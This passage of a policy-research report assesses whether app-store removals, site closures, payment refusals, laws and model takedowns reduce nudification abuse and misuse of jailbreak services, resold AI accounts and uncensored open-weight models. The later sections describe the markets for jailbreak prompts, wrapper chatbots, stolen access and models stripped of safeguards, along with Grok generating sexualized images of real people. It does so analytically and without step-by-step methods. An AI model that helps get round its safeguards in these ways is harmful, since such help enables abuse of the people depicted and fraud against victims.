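- **January:** 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue
- **April:** 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue
- **October:** 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue

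These figures are lifetime download totals, which can never go down for a fixed list of apps, so they don't show that downloads fell after the January removals and then rose enormously. The April figure is lower because it covers a different list. The October list is longer, and its apps average about 41 million downloads each, compared with 11 million in January. This suggests that the October list included more big general-purpose editors.

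The totals also count every download, whatever the person wanted the app for. One face-swapping app on the January list has had over 100 million installs on Google Play. When Daffalla and colleagues tested it, it blocked nude swaps with both images of women but allowed one with an image of a man. Its filters may have improved since January, but most people who installed it were probably making jokes or trying on costumes. Nobody knows what share of the 5.5 billion downloads led to a fake nude.

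Lifetime download totals can't show whether a removal worked. If an app has 10 million downloads when a store removes it, its total stays at 10 million whether the removal stops all new users or they get the same app from a website. New downloads per month for a fixed list of apps would be more useful, particularly alongside visits to websites that offer the same service.

### What users can do after a removal

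When Apple and Google removed apps during the October investigation, the apps kept working on the test phones that already had them. Delisting an app therefore does not stop its existing users, at least at first. The developer can keep serving them as long as the servers run.

Daffalla and colleagues found that, among the face-swapping apps whose privacy policies covered face data, 81 processed pictures on remote servers and 17 on the phone. A hosting company could stop any of those 81 apps from working for everyone who had installed it by cutting off its servers.

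People who don't yet have an app can also find a nudification website with one search in a phone's browser. Removing every nudification app from a store would therefore add only a little friction for someone willing to use a website. It would have more effect on people who would never have thought of making such an image if they hadn't seen an app for it in the store.

None of the audits by ISD, the Tech Transparency Project or Daffalla and colleagues followed users after a removal, so they don't show how many gave up instead of finding a substitute. The closest comparison in the evidence on websites is Pornhub's withdrawal from most American states with age-check laws, after which searches for its main rival rose sharply. This comparison could overstate how many users of a removed nudification app switch to a substitute, since nearly every pornography user knows of another site. It could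 also understate the number, because a user may already have another editing app installed.

A researcher could measure the effect of removals by finding apps that disappeared from only one store and comparing iPhone and Android users before and after the removal. There may be some such apps, because 38 were in both stores in January and the two companies made their decisions separately. News coverage and improvements to an app would affect both groups, and few people would buy a different phone to get it. The researcher would also need to count visits to the app's website and downloads of similar apps by users who lost access, or use that had only moved elsewhere would look like a reduction.

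A study like that would still measure use rather than harm. None of the store investigations links a removal to fewer fake nudes or fewer victims. They counted apps, and ISD says it didn't try to measure the amount of harm. Thorn's latest survey can't show whether the January removals reduced harm either, because it took place before them.

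## Did abuse fall when nudification tools and sites were restricted?

The app store audits counted apps, but other researchers have counted things closer to the harm, such as posts of fake sexual images, requests for them and the images a tool produced. Posts on three forums rose after the best-known deepfake site closed, while sexualized images from Grok on X fell sharply after xAI restricted it. Neither case includes a count of all the images people made, or of victims.

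### The closure of MrDeepFakes

On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, a bill to outlaw publishing intimate images of people without their consent. President Trump had already indicated he would sign it. MrDeepFakes shut down a week later, after a supplier cut it off. Nobody has confirmed that the bill prompted the supplier to act.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as a single shock and looked for its effect on three other sites. They collected posts from 48 weeks between November 2024 and September 2025. Website A, a large forum they chose not to name, has a section for fakes and deepfakes of well-known people. Website B is an imageboard where users tag their own posts. On 4chan, the third site, they studied a board for adult requests. In a sample of 1,000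 opening posts from that board, 86.1% asked for fake sexual images, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals.

For each section, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built a synthetic control from a weighted blend of other pornography sections on the same site. The table shows the average weekly gap between each section and its blend over the 23 weeks after the House vote.

| Section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank in permutation test |
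|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | New contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 |

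The permutation test ranks each section against the others by how much worse its blend fits after the event than before. A section that ranks first of 27 has a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. 4chan had only ten sections to rank, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.100, and the result could not have reached the usual 5% level however large the rise was.

The 737 extra posts are a substantial increase, since Website A's section averaged about 1,570 posts a week over the whole study. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between platforms and did not suppress it.

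### Too large to be displacement alone

Measuring displacement would require comparing the rise on these forums with the activity that disappeared with MrDeepFakes. The study does not do this, but its figures allow a rough comparison. An earlier count found 48,734 media posts on MrDeepFakes from 1,880 contributors, an average of about 134 posts a week over the site's seven years. The site may have been busier towards the end, but its posting rate would have had to be more than five times that average to match the rise on Website A alone.

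The contributor figures support the same conclusion. An extra 111 new contributors a week for 23 weeks comes to about 2,560, which is more than the earlier count of everyone who had posted media on MrDeepFakes. The same person could be counted more than once, because anyone who returned after two months without posting counted as new. Unless former MrDeepFakes members who had only watched began posting, much of the rise on Website A must have come from somewhere else.

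The study counted posts and didn't measure how the closure affected viewers, who made up almost all of the site's users. MrDeepFakes had over 650,000 users, and well under 1% of them posted media. If many of the viewers didn't find another site, the closure reduced the harm that comes from strangers seeing the images.

General growth in AI imagery could explain part of the rise. A blend of ordinary pornography sections can't reproduce a jump caused by something that affects only AI sections, such as the release of a better image tool. The permutation test shows that a section behaved unusually, but not why. Website B's results fit general growth fairly well. Use of its "AI-generated" tag grew, but that tag covers images of invented people as well as real ones. The "Fakes" tag, where displaced deepfakes of real people would seem to belong, barely moved relative to its blend. However, users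 choose the tags, and some may have stopped using "Fakes" as the law approached.

A better comparison would be AI images of people who don't exist, because the same improvements in technology apply to them, but the law and the closure of a deepfake site should affect them much less.

The rise on Website A also started before MrDeepFakes closed. Its section began to rise above the blend in mid-March and was clearly above it by mid-April, before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with a start date of March 16, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap in posts hardly changed, at 762.7 a week, but the test statistic rose from 79 to 635, perhaps partly because a shorter history is easier to fit. They suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. Users could hardly have anticipated that a supplier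 would cut off MrDeepFakes in May, so something other than the closure must have started the rise.

A 4chan outage from April 14 to 25 interrupted the data just before the vote. The request board was below its blend before the outage and above it afterwards. Civitai, the model-sharing site, tightened its rules in the same weeks, so some of the new requests may have come from people who could no longer find a model there.

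The study also does not test an enforced law. Trump signed the act on May 19, 2025, and platforms had another year to set up the removal process it requires, but the data end in September 2025. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on any of the three sites. As far as they could tell, Website A ignored all removal requests.

The results rule out the possibility that the new law and the loss of a famous site frightened people out of posting fake sexual images. In that case, posts should have fallen below the blends. They did so in only one of the seven comparisons, the "Celebrities" tag, and that difference was not statistically significant. People who wanted to post had other places to do it and kept posting.

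Something similar had happened before. As Ding and colleagues describe, many members of Reddit's deepfakes community moved to MrDeepFakes after Reddit banned it.

### Grok after the January limits

The restrictions on Grok applied to the tool that made the images, and researchers could see much of its output because Grok posted it publicly on X. xAI had added image editing to Grok in December 2025. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that around half of 20,000 images Grok posted between December 25 and January 1 showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing.

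X introduced its paywall on January 9. On January 14, xAI announced that Grok would no longer undress images of real people on X. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that the measures included blocking such images where they are illegal.

The effect on X was large. By January 13–14, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics. A New York Times analysis, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published among its hearing documents, found that the paywall had also significantly reduced the total number of images. If the share fell from 50% to 10%, that alone would have cut the number of such images by 80%. Because the total also fell, the real drop was probably larger.

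It is less clear which measure caused the drop. AI Forensics recorded the lower share at about the time of the second announcement, so either the paywall had deterred many of the people making sexualized images or X had tightened its filters before announcing it. The paywall can't have stopped everyone, because one woman told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users.

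### Requests and images

Attempts to make sexualized images also fell. ISD searched for public posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found over 428,000 between November 1 and April 1. Most were posted between the end of December and January 11, at the height of the news coverage. There were still about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March.

This decline has several possible causes. Some people presumably stopped asking once Grok refused or required payment. Others may have lost interest as the story left the news, which would have happened to some extent even without the limits. ISD's search could also have missed requests that were worded less obviously. The count had no comparison group, so it can't show how much each contributed.

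*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) found that Grok was still producing sexualized images of real people at users' request, although ISD thought it had stopped. The researchers collected about two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, and examined 50,041 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualized images of real people made at a user's request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the conversations with images. The cases continued throughout the five weeks. In 57 of them, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented.

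Comparing the 3% with the 50% from December doesn't show how much Grok improved, because the two studies counted different things. AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal clothing, including people who don't exist, while Fontana and colleagues counted only images that a user had explicitly asked to sexualize. Fontana and colleagues also had no data from before the limits, and they couldn't calculate how often Grok refused because they examined only conversations that ended in an image.

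Their data clearly show that a small group of users accounted for much of the remaining abuse. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. Most appeared only once, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of cases, and the nine most active for 20%, or about 34 images each. Suspending those nine accounts could have prevented a fifth of the abuse in the sample, if their owners hadn't opened new ones. This pattern would be expected if friction had driven away casual users and left determined ones, but without figures from early January, it is impossible to tell whether the abuse had been less concentrated before.

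### Did Grok's users go elsewhere?

The nearest substitute was the separate Grok app. That day, Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the paywall didn't cover it. The New York Times found that the later restrictions covered neither the app nor the website, and AI Forensics found that both could produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X.

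Nobody outside the company can count those images, because the app and website don't post them publicly. The fall on X is therefore an upper limit on the fall in sexualized output across Grok as a whole. Someone who wanted a picture for private use may still have been able to get one just as easily. The change did more to hinder people who wanted to humiliate a woman under her own post, since Grok would no longer reply there with the picture and they would have had to make it elsewhere and post it themselves.

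Later reports suggest that the problem continued. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters still obtained sexualized images after the new limits. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still available on the platform. The same month, Bell's *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (2026) reported that sexual uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, but this is weak evidence of abuse because those uses can include stories, chats and pictures of invented people.

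There is almost no evidence on whether users moved to other companies' tools. ISD's traffic estimate for nudification sites is an average for December to March, so it can't show whether traffic jumped in mid-January. Daily traffic for the same sites would be a simple check, because visits should have risen within days of the paywall if Grok's users moved there in large numbers.

The weeks before the limits show what happened when friction nearly vanished. Fontana and colleagues note that a single public reply on X replaced the separate steps of finding a tool, making an image and posting it. TechSpot reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour from Grok's account on January 5 and 6, compared with 79 an hour from the other leading websites combined.

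Many of the people who made these images with Grok had probably never made one until it took only a single reply. If demand were fixed, Grok's images should have replaced images people were already making elsewhere, but the other leading sites in Oh's comparison weren't producing nearly enough for that. Nudification services keep their output private and may have been making many more, so some replacement is possible. But it seems unlikely that thousands of people an hour had been using those services and all switched to Grok in the same fortnight.

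Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro are more doubtful about friction. They point out that dark web markets have kept growing even though they are hard to find and use, and infer that demoting sites in search results may deter few people. But the markets might have grown faster if they had been easier to find and use. Grok's users in January also included a great many people who may not have been willing to make the effort that dark web customers make.

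### Models that depict real people

Removing a downloadable model leaves existing copies in place, so the effect depends on how easily newcomers can find one. ISD cites research that identified nearly 35,000 public models of real people since late 2022, most of them on model-sharing marketplaces. If that count is comparable with the roughly 5,000 models that users moved to Hugging Face after Civitai's ban, only about one in seven reappeared there. Newcomers would then have fewer models to choose from, though the ones people saved may have been the most popular.

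Newer research shows how quickly models can be copied to other sites. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for uses that major model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. The biggest spike in new listings came in April 2025. Civitai tightened its content rules on April 23, and the next day a large batch of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. About 12% of the models in the study were still available after their original platform banned them.

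A batch that arrives in one day looks more like bulk copying than thousands of developers deciding to move. Every harmful model that Wang and colleagues found on the archive was a copy from another site. For 2,099 of those models, the archive linked to files on Hugging Face, which 424 accounts had uploaded. These copies therefore depend on a fairly small group of uploaders and a mainstream company that could remove many of the files.

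The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself hardly fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is a poor test of the ban on models of real people, because only 935 of the 23,947 models in the study imitated real people. Most produced other sexual content or copied characters that someone else owned.

Hugging Face changed its terms after pressure from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. People who upload models must now take steps to prevent the models from being used for child sexual exploitation material. No published count shows whether downloads have fallen since.

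### Services that left Australia

In September 2025, eSafety warned a British company whose three nudification services had featured in cases at Australian schools. The services were getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. By November the company had blocked Australian users.

eSafety (2026) reported in May that Australian traffic to another service, based in Argentina, had increased sharply over six months, reaching nearly 40,000 visits a month in March. Some of these visitors may well have come from the three services that left, but even if all of them did, they would account for only 40% of the lost visits. The other visitors could have moved to smaller sites, used a VPN or given up, and eSafety has not published a total that would show which.

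The Grok scandal also happened during those six months, and many people learned from it that such images were possible. The growth could therefore have come from publicity, displaced users, or people whose requests Grok had started to refuse.

eSafety then pursued the growing service too. eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* reports that it and two related services withdrew in June 2026, after an order to introduce age checks. The first three had by then returned under a new owner, with age checks in place. Altogether, the seven most-used services in Australia had left or taken steps to comply with the rules. Covering that many at once should leave fewer easy alternatives than closing three did, much as Britain's later piracy blocks did more than its first.

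The age checks may stop a 15-year-old from making a nude image of a classmate, but an adult who passes can still upload a colleague's photograph. The eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said that age checks were no "silver bullet" and that regulators "need to keep adding friction to the tech ecosystem". She expected the first withdrawal to have a "tangible impact" on the number of schoolchildren who become victims, but eSafety has not published victim counts from before and after it.

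The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (October 2026) reported that eSafety was still calling for stronger protections. A continuing surge wouldn't prove that the withdrawals failed, since the number of cases might have been higher without them. A more useful test would compare reports from schools in Australia with those from a similar country where the services stayed open, provided both countries recorded cases in the same way.

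### Refusing payment

Payment refusal could reduce use among regular customers, whom demotion barely affects. Many nudification services give away the first few images, so a curious newcomer may never have to pay, while a regular customer has to pay every month. Payment refusal also cuts the income that pays for servers, adverts and affiliate commissions, so fewer newcomers may arrive.

No study has compared the number of customers or images before and after a payment company withdrew its services. The existing evidence is about how operators adapt. Civitai lost card payments in May 2025 and, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, turned to cryptocurrency. It had tightened its content rules a month earlier, so even with good data on its users, it would be hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

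ISD looked for payment options on 181 nudification sites and examined 28 of them closely. Many sites listed ordinary card and payment companies, but some may have done so only to look trustworthy. On some sites, a "pay by card" button led to an intermediary that converted the payment into cryptocurrency, so the customer saw a familiar checkout but the card company may not have known what the payment was for. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars. One site with more than a million monthly visitors offered people $1,000 to $5,000 a month to collect money through their personal payment accounts.

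These arrangements suggest that refusal has made business harder for operators, who have to pay the middlemen, but they don't show that it has made buying much harder. A checkout that still takes cards adds almost no friction, whereas one that requires customers to open a cryptocurrency account might lose many of them. Researchers could test this by recording what a buyer has to do on the same group of sites, and how much traffic those sites get, before and after a payment company acts.

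### Laws against the images and the tools

The main laws are too new or too little studied for anyone to have measured their effect on abuse. They also restrict different things. The Take It Down Act covers the images but doesn't ban the tools, whereas Minnesota's law targets nudification services themselves. ISD describes recent British laws, which include the Crime and Policing Act 2026, as covering both making and sharing the images but providing weak oversight of app stores and payment systems. The European Commission is using an existing law, the Digital Services Act, to investigate X over Grok.

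Australia has gone furthest towards restricting access directly. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that a 2026 act lets eSafety issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites that exist mainly to make fake nudes. Before the act, eSafety's orders to nudification services relied on rules about child abuse material and children's access to pornography, and a service could comply by checking users' ages.

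Research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite found that the 2018 American law on sex advertising had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, while advertising and visits rose at offshore sites within months. The researchers could assess these effects because they had counts of arrests and violence as well as adverts. To judge restrictions on nudification tools in the same way, the nearest equivalent would be regular counts of fake-nude victims from schools, hotlines and large surveys, starting before a law takes effect.

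## Can jailbreak services and uncensored models be made harder to find?

Nobody regularly counts the victims of jailbreak services either, so researchers have mostly studied what sellers offer, what they charge and how long they last. The products also vary more than nudification services do. People who want an AI model without safeguards can look for any of four things, and making them harder to find works differently for each.

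| Product | What people get | Typical users | What it needs to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt | Text meant to make a commercial model answer requests it should refuse, usually free | Forum members with an ordinary account | A model whose developer hasn't yet fixed the weakness |
| Paid wrapper | A chatbot with its own brand and someone else's model behind it | Buyers who want something ready-made | A supplier's model, a website and a way to take money |
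| Resold access | Use of an account or access key, often a stolen one | People who want a leading model cheaply or can't get their own account | An account that nobody has closed |
| Uncensored model | A file to run on a computer, usually free | Hobbyists, and developers who build apps on it | Nothing, after the download |

Search engines and forums can do little about the sharing of jailbreak prompts, because anyone can paste the text into a message. The model's developer can do much more, since one change to the model can stop every copy of a prompt from working. People who sell wrappers and resold accounts need customers to find them, so restrictions on adverts, websites and payments can affect them. Making an uncensored model harder to find affects only people who don't already have a copy.

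### Sellers who cheat and disappear

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic study of this market. It covered nine underground marketplaces and forums up to October 2023 and found 14 services that offered to write malicious code, fraudulent emails or scam websites. Prices ranged from about $5 to $199 a month, compared with $399 for one piece of traditional malware. One service took in $28,325 in under two months before its seller announced it was closing because of media pressure.

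The researchers bought seven services, but three other sellers took their money and sent nothing. Such fraud adds friction. If three in ten sellers keep the money, a buyer who keeps trying pays on average 43% more than the advertised price for each product that arrives.

The services didn't last long either. Of the nine that the researchers obtained, four still worked in March 2024. Three had stopped working that January, when OpenAI retired the old models they ran on, and two had lost their websites. The sample is small, but the January failures show how much a wrapper depends on its supplier, since OpenAI ended three services at once without having to find the sellers.

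By contrast, 24 of the 25 adverts for these services were still up. Counting adverts would have shown almost no change in the market, even though more than half of the products in the sample had stopped working.

Paid wrapper services seemed to matter less by 2026. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied 97,895 discussions on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025, then extended the work to July 2026. Discussion of chatbots made for crime had declined since early 2024, and forum members had mostly turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. From late 2024 they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. People who said they had built one well-known criminal chatbot admitted that users could get the same or better results without it.

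New wrappers still appear. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one that was presented as an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Sophos' *AI in the underground* lists other AI tools on criminal marketplaces, several of them open source, though Sophos did not check whether they worked as advertised.

People disagree about how much these products help beginners. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the market matured in 2025 and made it easier for less skilled criminals to get started. In their study of forums, Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with criminal chatbots, and complaints from newcomers in 2026 suggested that AI coding tools still required a lot of expertise. Buyers' reports on the forums are better evidence of whether the products work than the sellers' offerings on which Google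 based its claim. But the forums are open to anyone, and people who make money from a method have a reason to keep quiet about it.

### Borrowed and stolen accounts

Someone who can't jailbreak a leading model, or who keeps hitting its usage limits, may look for cheap access through someone else's account. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in such accounts. They also saw a notable increase in scams after January 2026, generally by sellers who offered access to Anthropic's model Claude but didn't have it.

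Some of the AI access being sold is stolen. For *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) set up decoys and recorded 35,000 attack sessions aimed at exposed AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that a marketplace connected to the campaign resold access to more than 30 AI providers at a discount. According to Sysdig, the marketplace sold through Telegram and Discord and took PayPal and cryptocurrency. The 35,000 sessions were attacks on decoys, so they don't show how many customers the marketplace had.

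The best measurements of fraud come from a related gray market of resellers that offer leading models without the developers' permission. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 17 of these services in *Real Money, Fake Models*. Many of the customers they identified were academic researchers in places where official access is restricted, such as China. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

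Zhang and colleagues then tested 24 models sold by three of these resellers. Eleven failed a check of whether they were the models advertised. One model answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly when accessed through its developer, but only about 37% when accessed through the resellers. Sellers of stolen access may cheat even more, since their customers are unlikely to report them to the police.

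Buyers in such a market rely on reviews and sellers' reputations. Closing an established seller would remove one source, and it could also force that seller's customers to start again with sellers they have no reason to trust. None of these studies tested this.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

An uncensored model is a large file of numbers that an ordinary program can run without contacting its maker, so if a website deletes the file, every other copy still works.

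Volunteers compress these models by storing each parameter less precisely, which makes the files easy to keep and share and small enough to run on a home computer. At four bits per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter model takes up 3.5 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, 25 of which had over a million downloads each. Its definition of "uncensored" includes models that never had safeguards. The most popular model, with over 19 million downloads, was one of these, so the download figures are weak evidence of how many people wanted a model because it lacked safeguards.

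The newest study, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), counts only models from which someone deliberately removed the safeguards. It found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, not counting 8,164 compressed copies. The totals are approximate because an AI model sorted the entries and nobody checked its accuracy.

At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of those accounts published just one. Redistribution was much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest alone made 36%. That account takes public requests, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions.

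This concentration makes the redistributors an obvious place to add friction. After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models, including 936 compressed copies of uncensored ones. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them. It says copies persist elsewhere, but it didn't count how many of the 936 can still be found.

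Many uncensored models would probably remain available if one redistributor's compressed copies were removed. Other redistributors often compress the same original, sometimes in a different format, and other websites keep their own copies. If the original is still online, anyone with the right software can compress it again. People who have already downloaded a copy can upload it under a new name.

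But the copies are spread unevenly. Originals have 2.4 copies on average, while one producer's 192 models have about 1,800, or more than nine each. The other originals average 1.9, and some may have none. Lin, Li and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face also appeared on five other major platforms. The rest may exist on smaller sites or home computers, but a newcomer would have more trouble finding them if Hugging Face took them down.

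Removing particular models is also less effective when replacements are easy to make. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025, when a new tool reduced the work of removing safeguards to one command. The rate then rose to about 338 a month. A website that deleted every existing uncensored model would have to keep deleting new ones, because the ordinary models they are made from would still be available.

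### Available but harder to install

A model can stay available but become much less convenient to use. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the supply of new models jumped. This acceleration coincided with improvements to a popular registry that lets people install a model with a single command.

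One family of uncensored models appears in 30% of these projects. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family being available by default in that registry. Developers seem to choose whatever is easiest to install, even with thousands of alternatives. If so, a registry could reduce the use of uncensored models by delisting them, even though the files would remain available elsewhere.

The timing is only suggestive. AI coding tools were improving over the same period, so people may have been starting more software projects of every kind. A comparison with projects that used ordinary models from the same registry would help separate the two explanations. A separate count of the 411 projects that 10a Labs classified as explicitly malicious would also be useful, because the other 1,232 could have legitimate uses.

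### What companies have tried

**Legal action.** In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people over a scheme that used customers' stolen credentials to sell access to its AI services. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says a court order let the company seize a website important to the group. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* reports that the complaint accuses them of misusing the services to make non-consensual intimate images of celebrities, which makes this partly a nudification case.

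The seizure worried the people involved. Suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others published the lawyers' personal details. One email alleged that a proxy, a server that passes users' requests to the AI service, had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft treats this reaction as evidence of deterrence, but it gives no figures for use of the stolen accounts before and after the seizure. A year later, the marketplace in Cohen and Fogel's investigation was openly reselling access. This shows that the trade continued. The marketplace may have had no connection with Microsoft's defendants, though, so it is not evidence that the lawsuit failed to stop them.

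Google disables accounts that it links to misuse. But the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers now automate signing up for accounts and switching between them, sometimes exploiting free trials to avoid paying. A ban can therefore shut out a casual user who has only one account but may barely affect an attacker who has hundreds. Google hasn't published how many banned users return or how quickly, and both figures are needed to judge how well the bans work.

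**Removals by hosts.** Lin, Liao and colleagues also found 198 malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where people can build and share chatbots. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary chatbots. The researchers reported their findings to both companies in late 2023. By March 2024, 87 of the 125 on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available. The researchers found no clear evidence that their reports had led to the removals, and they didn't track whether users moved to the remaining chatbots.

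According to Lin, Li and colleagues, Hugging Face acts against uncensored models only when users report them. Neither their study nor 10a Labs' measured how use changed after models were removed from Hugging Face or projects were removed from GitHub.

**Search restrictions.** None of these market studies tested what happens when a search engine demotes or delists jailbreak services. The effect on criminal buyers would probably be limited, since many find sellers on forums, Telegram or Discord. Search restrictions could affect the general public more. Lin, Li and colleagues found 853 web apps advertising uncensored services in just seven online directories of AI tools. Those directories could delist the apps, and search engines could demote the directories, as they could lists of the "best" nudification sites.

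### How the users differ from nudification users

A nudification service automates nearly every step, so a teenager with no technical skill can harm a classmate in under a minute. A jailbroken chatbot usually leaves more for the user to do. Someone who wants to steal money with malicious code has to judge whether the code works, get it onto a victim's computer and find a way to collect the money. Hughes and colleagues found that AI mainly saves time for people who already have such skills. Fraudulent messages are the main exception, because writing them takes little expertise.

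Criminals also have substitutes for jailbreaking, because much of the programming behind online crime is ordinary programming and forums already offer ready-made scripts for much of the rest. Closing a jailbreak service might therefore leave the number of attacks unchanged. Substitutes are also getting easier to find for people who would rather use a private model. In 12 of the 32 forum listings about uncensored models that Lin, Li and colleagues examined, experienced users explained how to build a cheap alternative to the commercial services.

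Making the places where people exchange jailbreak prompts harder to find could affect regular users as well as newcomers. Anyone who depends on shared prompts has to find a new one whenever the old one fails, which often happened within a week, according to the forums themselves. Making nudification sites harder to find may affect regular customers less, because they can bookmark a site and return for months.

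Many users of uncensored models aren't interested in cybercrime. Of 52 web apps that ran on such models, 37 offered sexual role-play and only 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The number of users could therefore fall sharply because many people lost access to an erotic chatbot, without any fall in the number of attacks.

Harm per user is probably the most important difference. A nudification user can do serious harm, as the school case with more than 60 alleged victims shows, but each picture usually targets one person. A single piece of malicious code can hit thousands of organizations. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had a "zero-day" exploit, which attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and that it believed they had developed it with AI. It was the first such case Google had seen. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, and Google thinks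 it may have stopped them by finding the flaw first. Google doubted that the AI model was its own but did not identify it, so there is no evidence that a jailbreak service was involved.

### When a few people do most of the harm

Suppose 950 beginners each cause one unit of harm and 50 skilled users each cause 100, for a total of 5,950 units. A restriction that stopped 80% of the beginners would cut the number of users by 76% but reduce harm by only 13%. If harm were spread more evenly among users of nudification tools, the same fall in users would reduce harm by much more.

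These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how unequal the harm from jailbreak services is. But the example shows why a fall in visitors is even weaker evidence here than for nudification. The few people who could do the most harm are also the most likely to have private contacts, spare accounts or a model on their own computer.

The counterargument is that friction can reduce harm even if skilled users don't give up. If extra cost and delay made each of the 50 skilled users carry out 20% fewer attacks, harm would fall by 1,000 units, more than the 760 prevented by stopping most of the beginners. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that safeguards have kept criminals from building large automated operations, because methods stop working before anyone can base a lasting business on them. Such a business would have to get past the safeguards repeatedly, while a skilled person committing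 a single crime may need to do so only once.

This is plausible for profit-seeking criminals, many of whom make little money from each attempt. It is less convincing for a government-backed group with plenty of time and staff, and Hughes and colleagues accept that safeguards can't deter motivated attackers. Their evidence is also indirect. They infer the effect from forum complaints and the lack of a thriving market in automated tools, both of which could have other causes.

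Friction of this kind also has much less effect on someone who runs an uncensored model at home. That person is limited by the quality of the model and the cost of the hardware. Forum users in the study found offline models slower and far less useful than commercial ones. That gap could narrow as developers release better open models, since people now easily remove the safeguards from new ones.

Prices could help show whether restrictions affect skilled users. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of fake nudes to gauge how well safeguards work, and the same method could apply to jailbreak services. If a restriction is working, reliable access should cost more or stop working sooner, even if the number of adverts stays the same. Researchers would have to buy the products to find out, because advertised prices are unreliable when some sellers deliver nothing.

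## What are the costs and side effects of hiding tools?

Even when a restriction makes a harmful tool harder to reach, it can also draw attention to the tool, hide legitimate material, move abuse out of view, or teach people to evade other restrictions. Some of the best evidence comes from research on Chinese censorship. Censoring news is morally very different from hiding a nudification site, but both rely on friction, so the research helps predict how people will react.

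### When a block teaches evasion

On September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, used public posts tagged with a location to measure the effect. Anyone still posting from mainland China had to be using a VPN or similar tool. In their sample, the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% carried on.

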